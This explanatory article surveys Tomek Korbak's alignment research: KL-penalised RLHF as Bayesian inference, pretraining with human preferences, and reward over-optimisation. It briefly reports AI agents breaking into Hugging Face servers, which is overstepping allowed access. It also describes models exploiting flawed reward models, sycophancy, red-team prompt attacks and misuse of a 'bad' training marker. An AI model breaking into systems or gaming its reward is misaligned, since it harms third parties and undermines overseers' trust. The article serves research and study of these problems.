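# Tomek Korbak's research on aligning language models: feedback as Bayesian inference, pretraining with human preferences, and safety cases

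## Who Tomek Korbak is, and how language models learn from human feedback

Tomek (Tomasz) Korbak is an AI safety researcher who studies how to make language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, behave as people want. His main theoretical paper, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), written with Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley, explains reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual procedure for turning a raw language model into a helpful assistant. A second paper, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), brought human preferences into an earlier stage of training. His later work concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. It also examines whether people can oversee a model by reading its written reasoning.

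Korbak did his doctorate at the University of Sussex under Chris Buckley and Anil Seth, and signed his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024), in September 2023. In the acknowledgements, he traces half of the material to an internship with Hady Elsahar, Germán Kruszewski and Marc Dymetman, and names Perez as the strongest single influence on his research. He was also a visiting researcher at New York University, which the 2022 paper lists as an affiliation, and worked with Perez and Sam Bowman at FAR.AI, a research organisation whose page on him, *Tomek Korbak*, lists both papers. He later worked on training models to be honest at Anthropic, then on safety cases at the UK AI Security Institute, and then on monitoring AI agents at OpenAI, according to *Tomek Korbak*, his profile at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety. In 2023 he also co-wrote papers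 on sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and learning from written feedback, all listed among his posts in *Tomek Korbak*.

OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in autumn 2026; the *Wall Street Journal* broke the news on 1 October. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluation group that OpenAI had asked to audit an incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter published on 8 October, the three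 wrote that he had made every effort to follow the company's policies as they then stood. OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and that the firings were not about safety concerns (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It gave no details, so outsiders have little to check either account against.

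### A language model as a probability distribution

Korbak's early work relies on the literal definition of a language model as a program that assigns a probability to every possible text. The model treats a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Working from left to right, it uses the tokens so far to produce a probability for each token that might come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually appear gives the probability of the whole text. For example, if a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.6 after "The sky is", and a full stop a probability of 0.5 after "The sky is blue", then the continuation "blue." has a probability of 0.3.

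To generate text, a computer draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce different texts, and over many runs each text appears about as often as its probability implies. Korbak treats the model as a probability distribution over all possible texts, and a single answer as one draw from it.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, fits the distribution to a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. The principle is maximum likelihood: adjust the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the training text becomes as probable as possible. In practice the training program minimises the negative logarithm of the probability,

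loss(x) = −log p(x),

where x is a training text. The logarithm turns a product over tokens into a sum, so each token contributes its own share of the loss. A token that the model gave probability 0.3 contributes 1.20; if training raises that probability to 0.6, the contribution falls to 0.51. Repeated over enough text, this one exercise teaches a good deal. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, could translate, summarise and answer questions, although nobody had trained it specifically for those tasks.

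Nothing in the loss, however, distinguishes text worth imitating from text that merely exists. Suppose that three in ten replies to a certain kind of forum post are insults, and let q be the probability that the model gives to an insult. Its average loss on that choice is

−0.7 log(1 − q) − 0.3 log q,

which is lowest, at about 0.61, when q is exactly 0.3. A polite model that insults people only one time in a hundred has a loss of about 1.39, more than twice as high. Pretraining would push such a model back towards rudeness. Nor does it help to use a larger model or more text of the same kind, since both only bring q closer to 0.3.

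Korbak sorts the resulting failures by what the training text contains. Models produce insults and threats; reproduce private details such as addresses and passwords word for word; repeat common falsehoods and invent plausible sources; and give extra weight to the groups and opinions that the internet over-represents. In each case, the training objective, predicting text, differs from what the designers want, and optimising it better does not remove that difference.

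### From people's choices to a reward

Korbak uses "aligning a language model" to mean constraining its output to satisfy certain human preferences and making the preferred behaviour more likely. These are the preferences of the system's designers. He sets aside the question of whose preferences should count, which he considers important but separate.

The simplest method changes only the prompt, so that good behaviour becomes the probable continuation. But a prompt that works reliably is hard to find, because the number of candidates is enormous and no clear rule narrows the search. Another method is supervised fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training after pretraining, in which the model learns to imitate good answers supplied by people. In one experiment that Korbak cites, a model fine-tuned on only about 1,000 prompts and responses was competitive with RLHF in human ratings. But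 someone has to write or select the examples, and for many tasks it is far easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one.

RLHF uses that difference. First, people see two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, people chose from four texts at a time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people compared two summaries of the same online post.

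The next step turns these choices into a score that a computer can assign without asking anyone. A reward model is a program that reads a text x and returns a number r(x). Training assumes that the gap between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one text to the other:

probability that a person prefers x₁ to x₂ = σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂)),

where σ, the sigmoid function, converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two points 0.88. The training program then adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible, which is maximum likelihood again, with human judgments in place of internet text. Because only gaps matter, adding ten points to every score would change no prediction. The researchers behind *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* therefore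 fixed the scale by hand, so that texts from the original model had an average reward of 0 and a variance of 1. They also built the reward model out of the language model itself, since it has to understand the texts it scores.

The reliability of a reward model's scores depends on its annotators, who often disagree. According to figures collected by Korbak and colleagues, two annotators agreed on 68% of comparisons in the summarisation experiments and 72% in those for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. Many annotators came from the United States or Southeast Asia. The reward model comes closer to averaging the preferences of a particular group of paid workers than to measuring what people in general want. It can also give high scores to texts that no annotator would have liked.

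In the last step, the language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model stays fixed throughout. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and reward. The system being trained is called a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and here a whole answer counts as one action. An advantage over imitating a fixed set of examples is that the model gets feedback on its own current answers, so training corrects the mistakes it is making at that point.

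If the score were all that counted, the language model could drift anywhere the reward model happened to give high marks. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this step:

average reward − β × KL(tuned model, original model).

The original model is either the pretrained model or a version that has already had supervised fine-tuning, as in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT. β sets how much reward the new model must gain to justify moving a given amount away from the original.

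### What the KL penalty measures

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler. The KL divergence of one distribution, P, from another, Q, is

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible texts x. To read the formula, imagine drawing texts from P and noting for each how many times more probable it is under P than under Q. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

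Take a model that can give only two answers to some prompt, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 before tuning and 0.5 and 0.5 after. The divergence of the tuned model from the original is

0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

The other way round, it is

0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two models, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. RLHF puts the tuned model first, and the average therefore runs over what the tuned model writes. The penalty is very large when the tuned model produces texts that were nearly impossible under the original, and much smaller when it stops producing texts that the original wrote. If tuning removed the second of the model's two answers and left the first with probability 1, the penalty would be only log(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats. Moving all the probability to the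 second answer, the rare one, would give a penalty of log(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats.

Korbak and colleagues point out that ordinary training on examples, such as pretraining, also minimises a KL divergence, but in the reverse order, with the training data first and the model second. In the forum example, this divergence is 0.78 nats, the gap between the polite model's loss of 1.39 and the lowest possible loss of 0.61. The divergence is large when the model leaves out something that the data contain, which helps explain why a pretrained model picks up the bad along with the good.

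The two answers can illustrate the trade-off that β controls if the reward model scores the first 0 and the second 1. Before tuning, the average reward is 0.1 and the penalty is zero, for a total of 0.1. Moving to equal probabilities raises the average reward to 0.5 but adds a penalty that grows with β. With β at 0.5, the penalty is about 0.26 and the total rises to 0.24, so the move is an improvement. With β at 1, the penalty is 0.51 and the total falls slightly below zero, so the original probabilities are better. The totals before and after the move are equal when β is about 0.78.

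No computer can sum over every possible text, so training estimates the divergence from samples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method. For each token that the tuned model writes, the program takes the logarithm of its probability under the tuned model, subtracts the logarithm of its probability under the original, and multiplies the difference by β. The penalty accumulates token by token, while the reward usually comes only at the end of the answer. The penalty for a single sample can be negative. In the example, the first answer contributes −0.59 and the second 1.61, and since each appears half the time, the divergence is their average, 0.51.

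### The question open in 2022

Researchers had good practical reasons for the penalty, but the reasons varied. In 2019 they used it to stop the tuned model from moving too far from the original. A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* said it encouraged exploration, which would deter the model from collapsing to a single kind of output. For InstructGPT, the stated purpose was to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, which means training so hard on an imperfect score that the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. The 2026 survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* still calls RLHF "fiddly" and lists over-optimisation and loss of variety among its documented failures.

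If the penalty only guards against errors in the reward model, a better reward model would justify a smaller β, down to zero for a perfect one. If the penalty is there to preserve variety, even a perfect reward model would not make it unnecessary, but then it is unclear why variety should enter the objective as a KL divergence, in this direction, from this starting model. Korbak and colleagues observed in 2022 that, despite RLHF's popularity, the motivation for the penalty "is not widely understood". They asked whether it was a practical trick that happened to work, or whether the same formula could be derived from a general principle.

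## Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference, 2022

Korbak and colleagues answered that the formula follows from a general statistical principle, Bayesian inference. They treat the original model as a prior, meaning the probabilities held before seeing any evidence, and the reward as the evidence. Training with a KL penalty then updates the prior using Bayes' rule. Their argument starts with what goes wrong without the penalty.

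### Collapse under reward alone

Without the penalty, the objective is the average reward of the texts the model writes. Suppose a model can write only three texts, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. The average reward is 0.4. As probability moves to the third text, the average keeps rising until the model writes only that text. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse.

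Korbak and colleagues place the fault in the objective, which does not reward keeping any of the original model's variety. Better exploration or a better reward model would not fix this. A training program that explored perfectly, trying every possible text equally often, would only find the top-scoring text sooner. With a perfect reward model, the top-scoring text would be the best one, but the optimum would still be to produce only that text.

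An example comes from *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) by Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, two of whom later supervised Korbak's internship work. The three fine-tuned GPT-2 to use the word "Paris", which it originally did in about one text in 2,000. A text earned a reward of 1 if it contained the word and 0 if it did not. Trained on this reward alone, the model repeated "Paris" over and over, although a second mention earned no extra reward.

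The reward did not require that outcome. Every text containing "Paris" scores 1, so a model that wrote varied sentences about the city would have done equally well. The example shows that the objective does nothing to preserve variety, but not that it always destroys it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and attributes collapse among outcomes of similar quality to the average-reward objective itself.

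### The penalty as a prior

Write π for the model in training and π₀ for the original. The penalised objective is

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β·KL(π, π₀),

where E[r(x)] is the average reward. Both terms are averages over texts that π writes, so they combine into one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(x) [r(x) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x))].

Because r(x) equals β log exp(r(x)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) log( π(x) / [π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)] ).

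The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Call its sum Z, and divide by it:

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Putting Z·π*(x) in place of the bracket gives

J(π) = β log Z − β·KL(π, π*).

Training cannot change Z, which depends only on the original model, the reward and β. The remaining KL divergence is lowest when π equals π*, so π* maximises the penalised reward, and maximising that reward is the same as minimising the divergence from π*. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues proved the same equivalence in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022). They noted that *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had mentioned the optimum without deriving it.

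For the three texts, with β at 1, the formula multiplies the original probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The results sum to 1.98, and dividing by that sum gives the new probabilities. Other values of β give very different models:

| | Text 1 (reward 0) | Text 2 (reward 1) | Text 3 (reward 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| β = 10 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
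| β = 0.1 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

At β = 1, the objective is 0.68 at the optimum, 0.40 for the original model, and −0.30 for a model that writes only the third text. At β = 0.1, the optimal model gives the third text more than 99.9% of the probability, so it can still collapse if the penalty is too weak.

The appendix to the 2022 paper makes the link to Bayes' rule explicit. Let the reward be the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Then exp(r(x)) is that probability, and Bayes' rule gives

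P(x | inoffensive) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)) / P(inoffensive),

which is π* with β at 1. In Bayesian terms π* is the posterior, the updated set of probabilities: how often the original model would have written each text, given that the text was inoffensive. This reading needs rewards of zero or less, but subtracting the same number from every reward leaves π* unchanged. Taking 2 off each reward in the example turns them into acceptance probabilities of 0.14, 0.37 and 1.

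Setting β below 1 means counting the same evidence more than once. A β of 0.1 raises each acceptance probability to the tenth power, as if ten independent readers had all approved the text. Korbak and colleagues absorb β into the reward, which is algebraically valid but doesn't settle how much evidence a given score should represent.

Statisticians often cannot work with a posterior directly, so they use variational inference to look for the closest distribution within a family they can handle. Here the family consists of every distribution the neural network can represent, and RLHF searches it for the member closest to π*. With β at 1, the objective J equals log Z, the logarithm of the probability of the evidence, minus KL(π, π*), so J can never exceed log Z.

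The derivation explains why the penalty is a KL divergence, why it is taken in this direction and why it is measured from this model. Together, these choices turn reward maximisation into Bayesian updating. The derivation does not establish that an exponentiated reward is the right way to express what people want. Korbak and colleagues call this form the standard choice and mention alternatives.

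### Choosing a target and approximating it

Korbak and colleagues see the main practical benefit of the Bayesian view as splitting alignment into modelling, which is choosing a target distribution, and inference, which is finding a way to generate text from it. A bad result can come from a target that misstates people's preferences or from a method that fails to reach a good target, and these two problems need different remedies.

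Take a chatbot that must never swear but may otherwise behave as before. Its target is

π*(x) = π₀(x) b(x) / Z,

where b(x) is 1 if the text contains no curse word and 0 if it contains one. (The published paper prints these values the wrong way round, which would define a chatbot that swears in every text.) If 4% of the original model's texts contain a curse, Z is 0.96. Each clean text becomes about 4% more probable, and the clean texts keep their proportions to one another.

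Rejection sampling reaches this target without any training. The computer draws a text from the original model, discards it if it contains a curse and draws again. For graded rewards, it keeps each text with a probability based on its reward. In the three-text example at β = 1, it would keep about 27% of draws, so each accepted text would take nearly four attempts on average. For "Paris" it would take about 2,000. Fine-tuning requires extra computation only once, and the model then generates at normal speed, but it may only approximate the target. In an online summary of the paper, Korbak suggested that developers might use sampling to try out a target before training on it.

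### The case against calling it reinforcement learning

Generation with distributional control (GDC), which Khalifa and colleagues introduced and Korbak helped to develop, makes the two jobs explicit. It first sets the target as the distribution closest to the original model among those that meet some stated conditions. If the condition is that every text must mention Paris, the target is again π₀(x)b(x)/Z, where b(x) is 1 for texts that contain the word and 0 for the rest. The training program then samples texts from a model, weights each by its target probability divided by its probability under that model, and makes texts with large weights more probable. This minimises KL(π*, π), whereas RLHF minimises KL(π, π*).

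GDC can also impose conditions on the whole set of outputs. Khalifa and colleagues used it to try to make half of a model's generated biographies about women, a condition that no score for a single text can express. The share rose from about 7% to about 36%.

GDC does not maximise its weights, although they look like rewards. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues showed that there is nothing to maximise, because the weights' average over the model's own texts is always Z, up to a constant factor. Korbak and colleagues used this result in what they call a double dissociation argument, which shows that two things can occur separately. Reinforcement learning leads to collapse without divergence minimisation, while divergence minimisation works without reinforcement learning, both in GDC and in ordinary supervised training. They concluded that RLHF succeeds because it minimises a divergence, and that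 "reinforcement learning" is a redescription that happens to fit.

The experiments by Khalifa and colleagues give this argument mixed support. Across 17 tasks with GPT-2, training on reward alone soon produced high scores and heavy repetition. GDC stayed closest to the original model and gave the most varied text, although some of its outputs still did not meet the condition when training stopped. But reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which the researchers also tested, gave less varied text and was less stable than GDC. When they rewarded very positive text, two sentences accounted for 7,978 of 10,000 samples, one of them "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!"

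The reward in that test was binary, so π* would have kept positive texts in their original proportions, and two sentences are unlikely to have made up most of GPT-2's positive texts. It is more likely that the target was varied and training failed to reach it. This supports separating targets from approximations. It also weakens the double dissociation, since minimising the right divergence in theory was not enough to keep variety in practice.

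### Objections and replies

Korbak's online summary drew objections from other researchers. One argued that a model should often have no randomness, because the best answer to a question is not random. Another gave the example of a maze, where taking the shortest path is better than spreading probability over several short ones. The paper partly answers these objections by arguing that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor. In translation and question answering, methods that compare many samples to choose an answer do better. But these methods use variety to find one good answer, which is close to what the critics wanted.

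The first critic added that developers who want variety should put it in the reward. To get ten different solutions, they could score each attempt on whether it solves the problem given that the earlier attempts failed. To the critic, keeping the model close to web text looked like a stopgap. Korbak replied that web text already contains much human knowledge and many human values, and may need only a small adjustment. He added that a reward model then has to be accurate only on text resembling web text, and that a Bayesian should not trust it blindly. This is a reasonable defence of the penalty as protection against errors in the reward, the reason OpenAI gave in the InstructGPT work. It does not show that web text has the right amount or kind of variety.

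A third commenter took Korbak's side. If people never learn to give reliable feedback on something as hard as whether an answer is true, the penalty at least lets their feedback select a conditioned version of a model that predicts text well. (Conditional training, which Korbak studied in 2023, is another way to condition a model.)

The objection about agents was more fundamental. A model that queries a search engine or talks with a user affects what it will see next, so it seems natural to think of it as having a policy. Korbak replied that such a model is a collection of distributions, one for each situation, but conceded that people might want each to collapse to the best action. He thought the disagreement depended on whether people want a decision-maker or a source of knowledge whose reasoning resembles that in its training text.

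Jacob Hilton doubted that the KL penalty was special. As long as training changes the model only a little, he expected any reasonable limit on change to work, including the limit on each update built into PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. Korbak answered that such limits are implicit KL penalties and still amount to updating a prior. This is only loosely true, because the derivation of π* requires the explicit penalty. Gao and colleagues (2023) found that adding an explicit penalty raised the reward model's score for a given distance from the original model but did not increase true reward, which supports Hilton's view.

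Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that they took the reward model as given, although a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. They also could not explain why, in experiments by Bai and colleagues, average reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For small changes, π* behaves this way because the gain in reward is proportional to 1/β and the divergence to the square of 1/β, but this does not explain why the pattern lasted throughout training.

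They also admitted that the theory offers little help in choosing settings such as β. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10* for the RLHF Book, the 2019 researchers chose a target divergence and let a controller raise β when the model drifted too far and lower it when the model stayed too close. Because π* depends on β, it also changes during training under this scheme.

### Later work on the formula

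The formula for π* proved useful almost at once. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the reward:

r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z.

Since only gaps between rewards matter, the unknown Z cancels. In the three-text example at β = 1, the log ratios for the third and first texts are 1.32 and −0.68, which differ by 2, the gap in reward. Developers can therefore adjust the language model directly to make people's recorded choices probable, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method did at least as well as standard RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue. Rafailov and colleagues credit the formula to several earlier works, so their method did not grow solely out of Korbak's work, but it reaches the same target by a different method.

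The formula also casts doubt on the claim that the penalty preserves variety. Under π*, the ratio of two texts' probabilities is their original ratio multiplied by exp(reward gap/β). GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) worked out the consequences for common settings in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. With β at 0.001, a reward gap of only 0.1 makes the better of two originally equally likely texts more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that the penalty rules out collapse because every option open to the original model keeps a nonzero probability, but a text with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice.

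If two answers earn the same reward, as two correct solutions to a maths problem usually do, the optimal model keeps the original ratio of their probabilities, whatever the value of β. A rare correct solution therefore stays rare relative to a common one, however weak the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. Across a range of penalties, the model ended up producing only one number in all but one run, usually 1, which the original model favoured. The exact optimum would have kept the original ratio, so the runs that settled on 2 must have missed it.

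To fix this, GX-Chen and colleagues add reward to good answers that are improbable under the original model, just enough to make all good answers equally likely under π*. In many runs, the model then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The modified reward favours variety, as Korbak's critic had recommended. To find the right amount to add, they followed Korbak's recommendation and wrote down the target distribution first. They agree with him that KL-regularised training "is inherently a distribution matching problem", but disagree with him about whether the usual target is varied.

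*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined the other defence of the penalty, that staying near the original model protects against a faulty reward. It treated each score as true quality plus an error. If very large errors are exponentially rare and unrelated to quality, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. If very large errors are more common than that, or "heavy-tailed", the protection can fail completely. A model can then raise its average score without limit by very rarely writing a wildly overrated text, which barely increases KL divergence and leaves true quality at its original level. In Korbak's formula, a heavy-tailed reward makes Z infinite for every β, so there is no posterior to approximate. Real models write texts of limited length, which keeps Z finite, but sufficiently extreme scores could have much the same effect.

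The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared safe in this respect. A search for texts that would fool the larger one found a text that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. That text was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. However, the search covered a tiny share of possible texts, and real errors are probably not independent of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online version of the work, proposes capping how much training can raise the odds of any single action, which would give some protection even against heavy-tailed errors.

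Some developers now train reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, with no KL penalty. Lambert shows one such run, in which an open model with 7 billion parameters learned directly from rewards for verifiably correct answers. Over about a million episodes, the reward rose, while the divergence from the original model rose and then fluctuated. Lambert describes the curve as healthy. So reinforcement learning without a KL penalty does not always end in collapse, at least when the reward is hard to exploit and training stops well short of the optimum. Hilton had expected roughly this. But a model could produce the same reward and divergence curves while settling on one way of solving each problem.

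## Human preferences in pretraining, 2023, and later tests

In his 2022 account of RLHF, Korbak treated the pretrained model as a given prior, including any insults and private details it had learned from the internet. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) then tried to improve the prior itself. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, they scored the training text for how well it satisfied a preference and used those scores throughout pretraining, a method they called pretraining with human feedback (PHF).

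Korbak and colleagues wanted a model that learns from objectionable text without imitating it. Deleting that text before training would be simpler, but they thought the drawbacks too great, because deletion leaves less text to learn from and can make a model less robust when it is later given such material.

### How conditional training works

The experiment used models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained them from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. There were three tasks, each with its own automatic scorer:

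- For toxicity, a classifier estimated the probability that a sentence was rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion.
- For personal information, a program counted items such as names, email addresses and phone numbers.
- For Python code, a checker counted violations of PEP 8, the language's style guide.

Only the toxicity classifier was trained mainly on people's judgments, so "human feedback" is a loose description of the other two.

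The most successful method was conditional training. A program splits each document into sentences, or code into lines, and scores each one. It puts a "good" marker in front of those that reach a threshold and a "bad" marker in front of the rest. Suppose a forum post reads "Thanks for the recipe. You are an idiot." The first sentence gets a "good" marker and the second a "bad" one. The model then trains on the marked text with the ordinary pretraining loss, so it learns to predict both kinds of sentence and which marker goes with each. Generation starts from a "good" marker, with the probability of the "bad" marker set to zero.

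For a single sentence after a "good" marker, the model is trained to match the distribution of training sentences that pass the threshold. This distribution has the same form as the posterior for the chatbot that never swears, with the training data as the prior. The thresholds were strict. In the toxicity task, a sentence counted as good only if its estimated probability of being toxic was at most 0.00056. In the other two tasks, a single detected item or violation made a sentence or line bad. The program also left a random 1% of sentences unmarked, which slightly improved the model's general ability.

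Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with standard pretraining and four other objectives:

- Filtering drops documents with a low average score and repeats the rest until the model has seen the same number of tokens.
- Unlikelihood training treats good segments normally, but on bad ones it raises the probability of every token except the one that actually appears.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's contribution to the loss by exp(reward/β), so better text counts for more.
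- Advantage-weighted regression does the same with the amount by which the reward exceeds the model's own prediction of it.

### What the 2023 experiment found

After standard pretraining, the average toxicity score of 4,096 generated texts was 0.0141. After conditional training it was 0.0011, about 13 times lower, and it was still falling when training ended. The model lost little general ability. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that each model gets some extra training for, Korbak and colleagues report an average of 71.4 for the conditional toxicity model and 72.1 for the standard one. In the personal information task, the conditional model averaged 72.5 on GLUE, against 72.1 for the standard one. Reward-weighted regression on the toxicity data led to a much lower GLUE average of 58.2, not far above the 53.4 of a network with no pretraining. Conditional training somewhat reduced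 the variety of the output but did not cause distribution collapse.

Filtering did better on code. It produced the fewest style violations and was the only method to match standard pretraining on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, when each model had 100 attempts per problem. But by the researchers' main measure of general ability, the KL divergence from a larger OpenAI model, filtering appeared to do the most damage on the Python task. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this measure favours models trained in the standard way, so the HumanEval results are probably a better guide to whether the code works.

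The researchers also attacked their models with prompts written by InstructGPT. In each of ten rounds, they gave it four prompts that had already drawn bad responses, and it wrote 20 similar ones. By the end, the conditional models' average scores on toxicity and personal information were up to ten times lower than those of the standard models. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal information, and the model it trained to avoid toxicity was very poor at predicting the last word of a passage.

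The scores of every PHF model were still rising after the tenth round, so the search had not found the worst prompts. In the appendix to the published paper, the most effective toxicity prompt listed for the standard model produced an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditional model. The order reversed for personal information, which shows that a model can leak less on average and still leak more when someone finds the right prompt. A list of email addresses produced a score of 0.058 from the conditional model, while the worst prompt listed for the standard model produced 0.036.

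Another limit is that the same scorer labelled the training text and judged the output. If the toxicity classifier misses veiled insults, it will mark them "good" in training and miss them again in testing. The experiment shows that pretraining can make a model's output score very well on a given scorer, which is a weaker result than showing that the output satisfies people.

### The fresh start hypothesis

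Developers usually apply human feedback only after pretraining. To compare this with using feedback from the start, Korbak and colleagues took standard models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and used feedback for the rest. On personal information, conditional training from the start scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for feedback on the last half of the data and 0.0023 for feedback on the last tenth. (Both the preprint and the published paper label the last figure "3.3B tokens", the length of the whole run, but based on the set-up it should be roughly 300 million.) The conditionally pretrained model took ten rounds of attack to reach the score that a fine-tuned model had after one.

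In an online post also called *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, the researchers proposed what they called the fresh start hypothesis as an explanation. It holds that a model learns good behavior more easily than it unlearns bad behavior, though they said they had no strong evidence for this. Other work had found that language models retain their training data even while learning new tasks, and that larger models retain more. But nobody knew whether this would hold when the training objective pushed a model to forget.

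The comparison cannot settle the matter, because the models given feedback later also received less of it, and Korbak and colleagues concluded that alignment is closely tied to the quantity of feedback. The later-feedback models were also at a disadvantage because adding two unfamiliar markers to a trained model made it worse for about the first 100 million tokens, a third of the shorter fine-tuning run.

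The comparison also omits RLHF. The team tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but, according to a footnote, left it out because the results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. The reason given in the online post is different: supervised fine-tuning allowed a fairer comparison. The experiment shows that PHF has an advantage over supervised fine-tuning in very small models, but it did not test whether PHF beats well-tuned RLHF in a large one.

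### Cost, the "bad" mode and safety

Readers of the post objected that scoring an entire training corpus and pretraining from scratch is far more expensive than fine-tuning. The authors answered that a small, efficient reward model could do the scoring for a fraction of the cost of pretraining, and that developers could reuse the scores in many training runs. This addresses the cost of scoring, but a developer who changes the preferences still has to pretrain again. One reader suggested developing the reward model through fine-tuning before pretraining with it. The authors conceded that PHF would probably need more data than RLHF to produce a usable assistant, and presented it as a way to reduce the amount of RLHF needed.

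Another reader worried that someone could use the "bad" marker to make the model produce bad text on purpose. The authors had tried this, and the model did tend to write toxic text, though not always, because the threshold was so strict that about 95% of sentences carried the "bad" marker. The reader proposed deleting the marker from the model before release, or filling half the "bad" text with random noise to make that mode useless. A different reader expected noise to harm the "good" mode as well, since the model needs the bad examples to learn the difference, and the authors agreed. Deleting the marker is easy, but anyone who has the model's parameters could try to recover it.

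Korbak and his co-authors also gave three reasons, which they labelled as hypotheses, why conditional training might be safer than RLHF. RLHF pushes a model towards the highest score it can find, while conditional training only teaches it to imitate text that scores above a threshold, so it has no incentive to go beyond "good enough". The model also never learns from its own output, so it cannot influence its training data. Finally, it remains a predictor of web text, and its behaviour may be easier to reason about than that of a system trained to pursue reward.

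The argument about scores is the most convincing. If 1% of the sentences the scorer labels "good" are actually bad, a model that imitates those sentences well will produce bad ones about 1% of the time, whereas reinforcement learning can find such errors and train the model to repeat them. The other arguments concern models that plan and pursue goals, and a model with 124 million parameters is too weak to test those arguments.

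### Tagging, filtering and adding text

Academic work on the idea then paused for about two years, according to Roger Dearnaley, who has promoted the idea online since 2023 and recounts its history in *Pretraining on Aligned AI Data Dramatically Reduces Misalignment*. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues returned to it with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They removed harmful passages from the training text, added new text and tagged what was harmful.

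They measured how often a model carried out harmful requests. Immediately after the usual safety fine-tuning, all the models refused almost every time. Differences appeared only after further fine-tuning on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety but weakened the refusals. The model pretrained on raw web text then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. Training on only the safest text raised the rate to 43.8%, perhaps because the model had never seen what it was supposed to refuse. The rate fell to 33.6% when they added harmful passages rewritten with explanations of their dangers, to 25.1% when they added examples of refusals, and to 20.0% when they added moral lessons.

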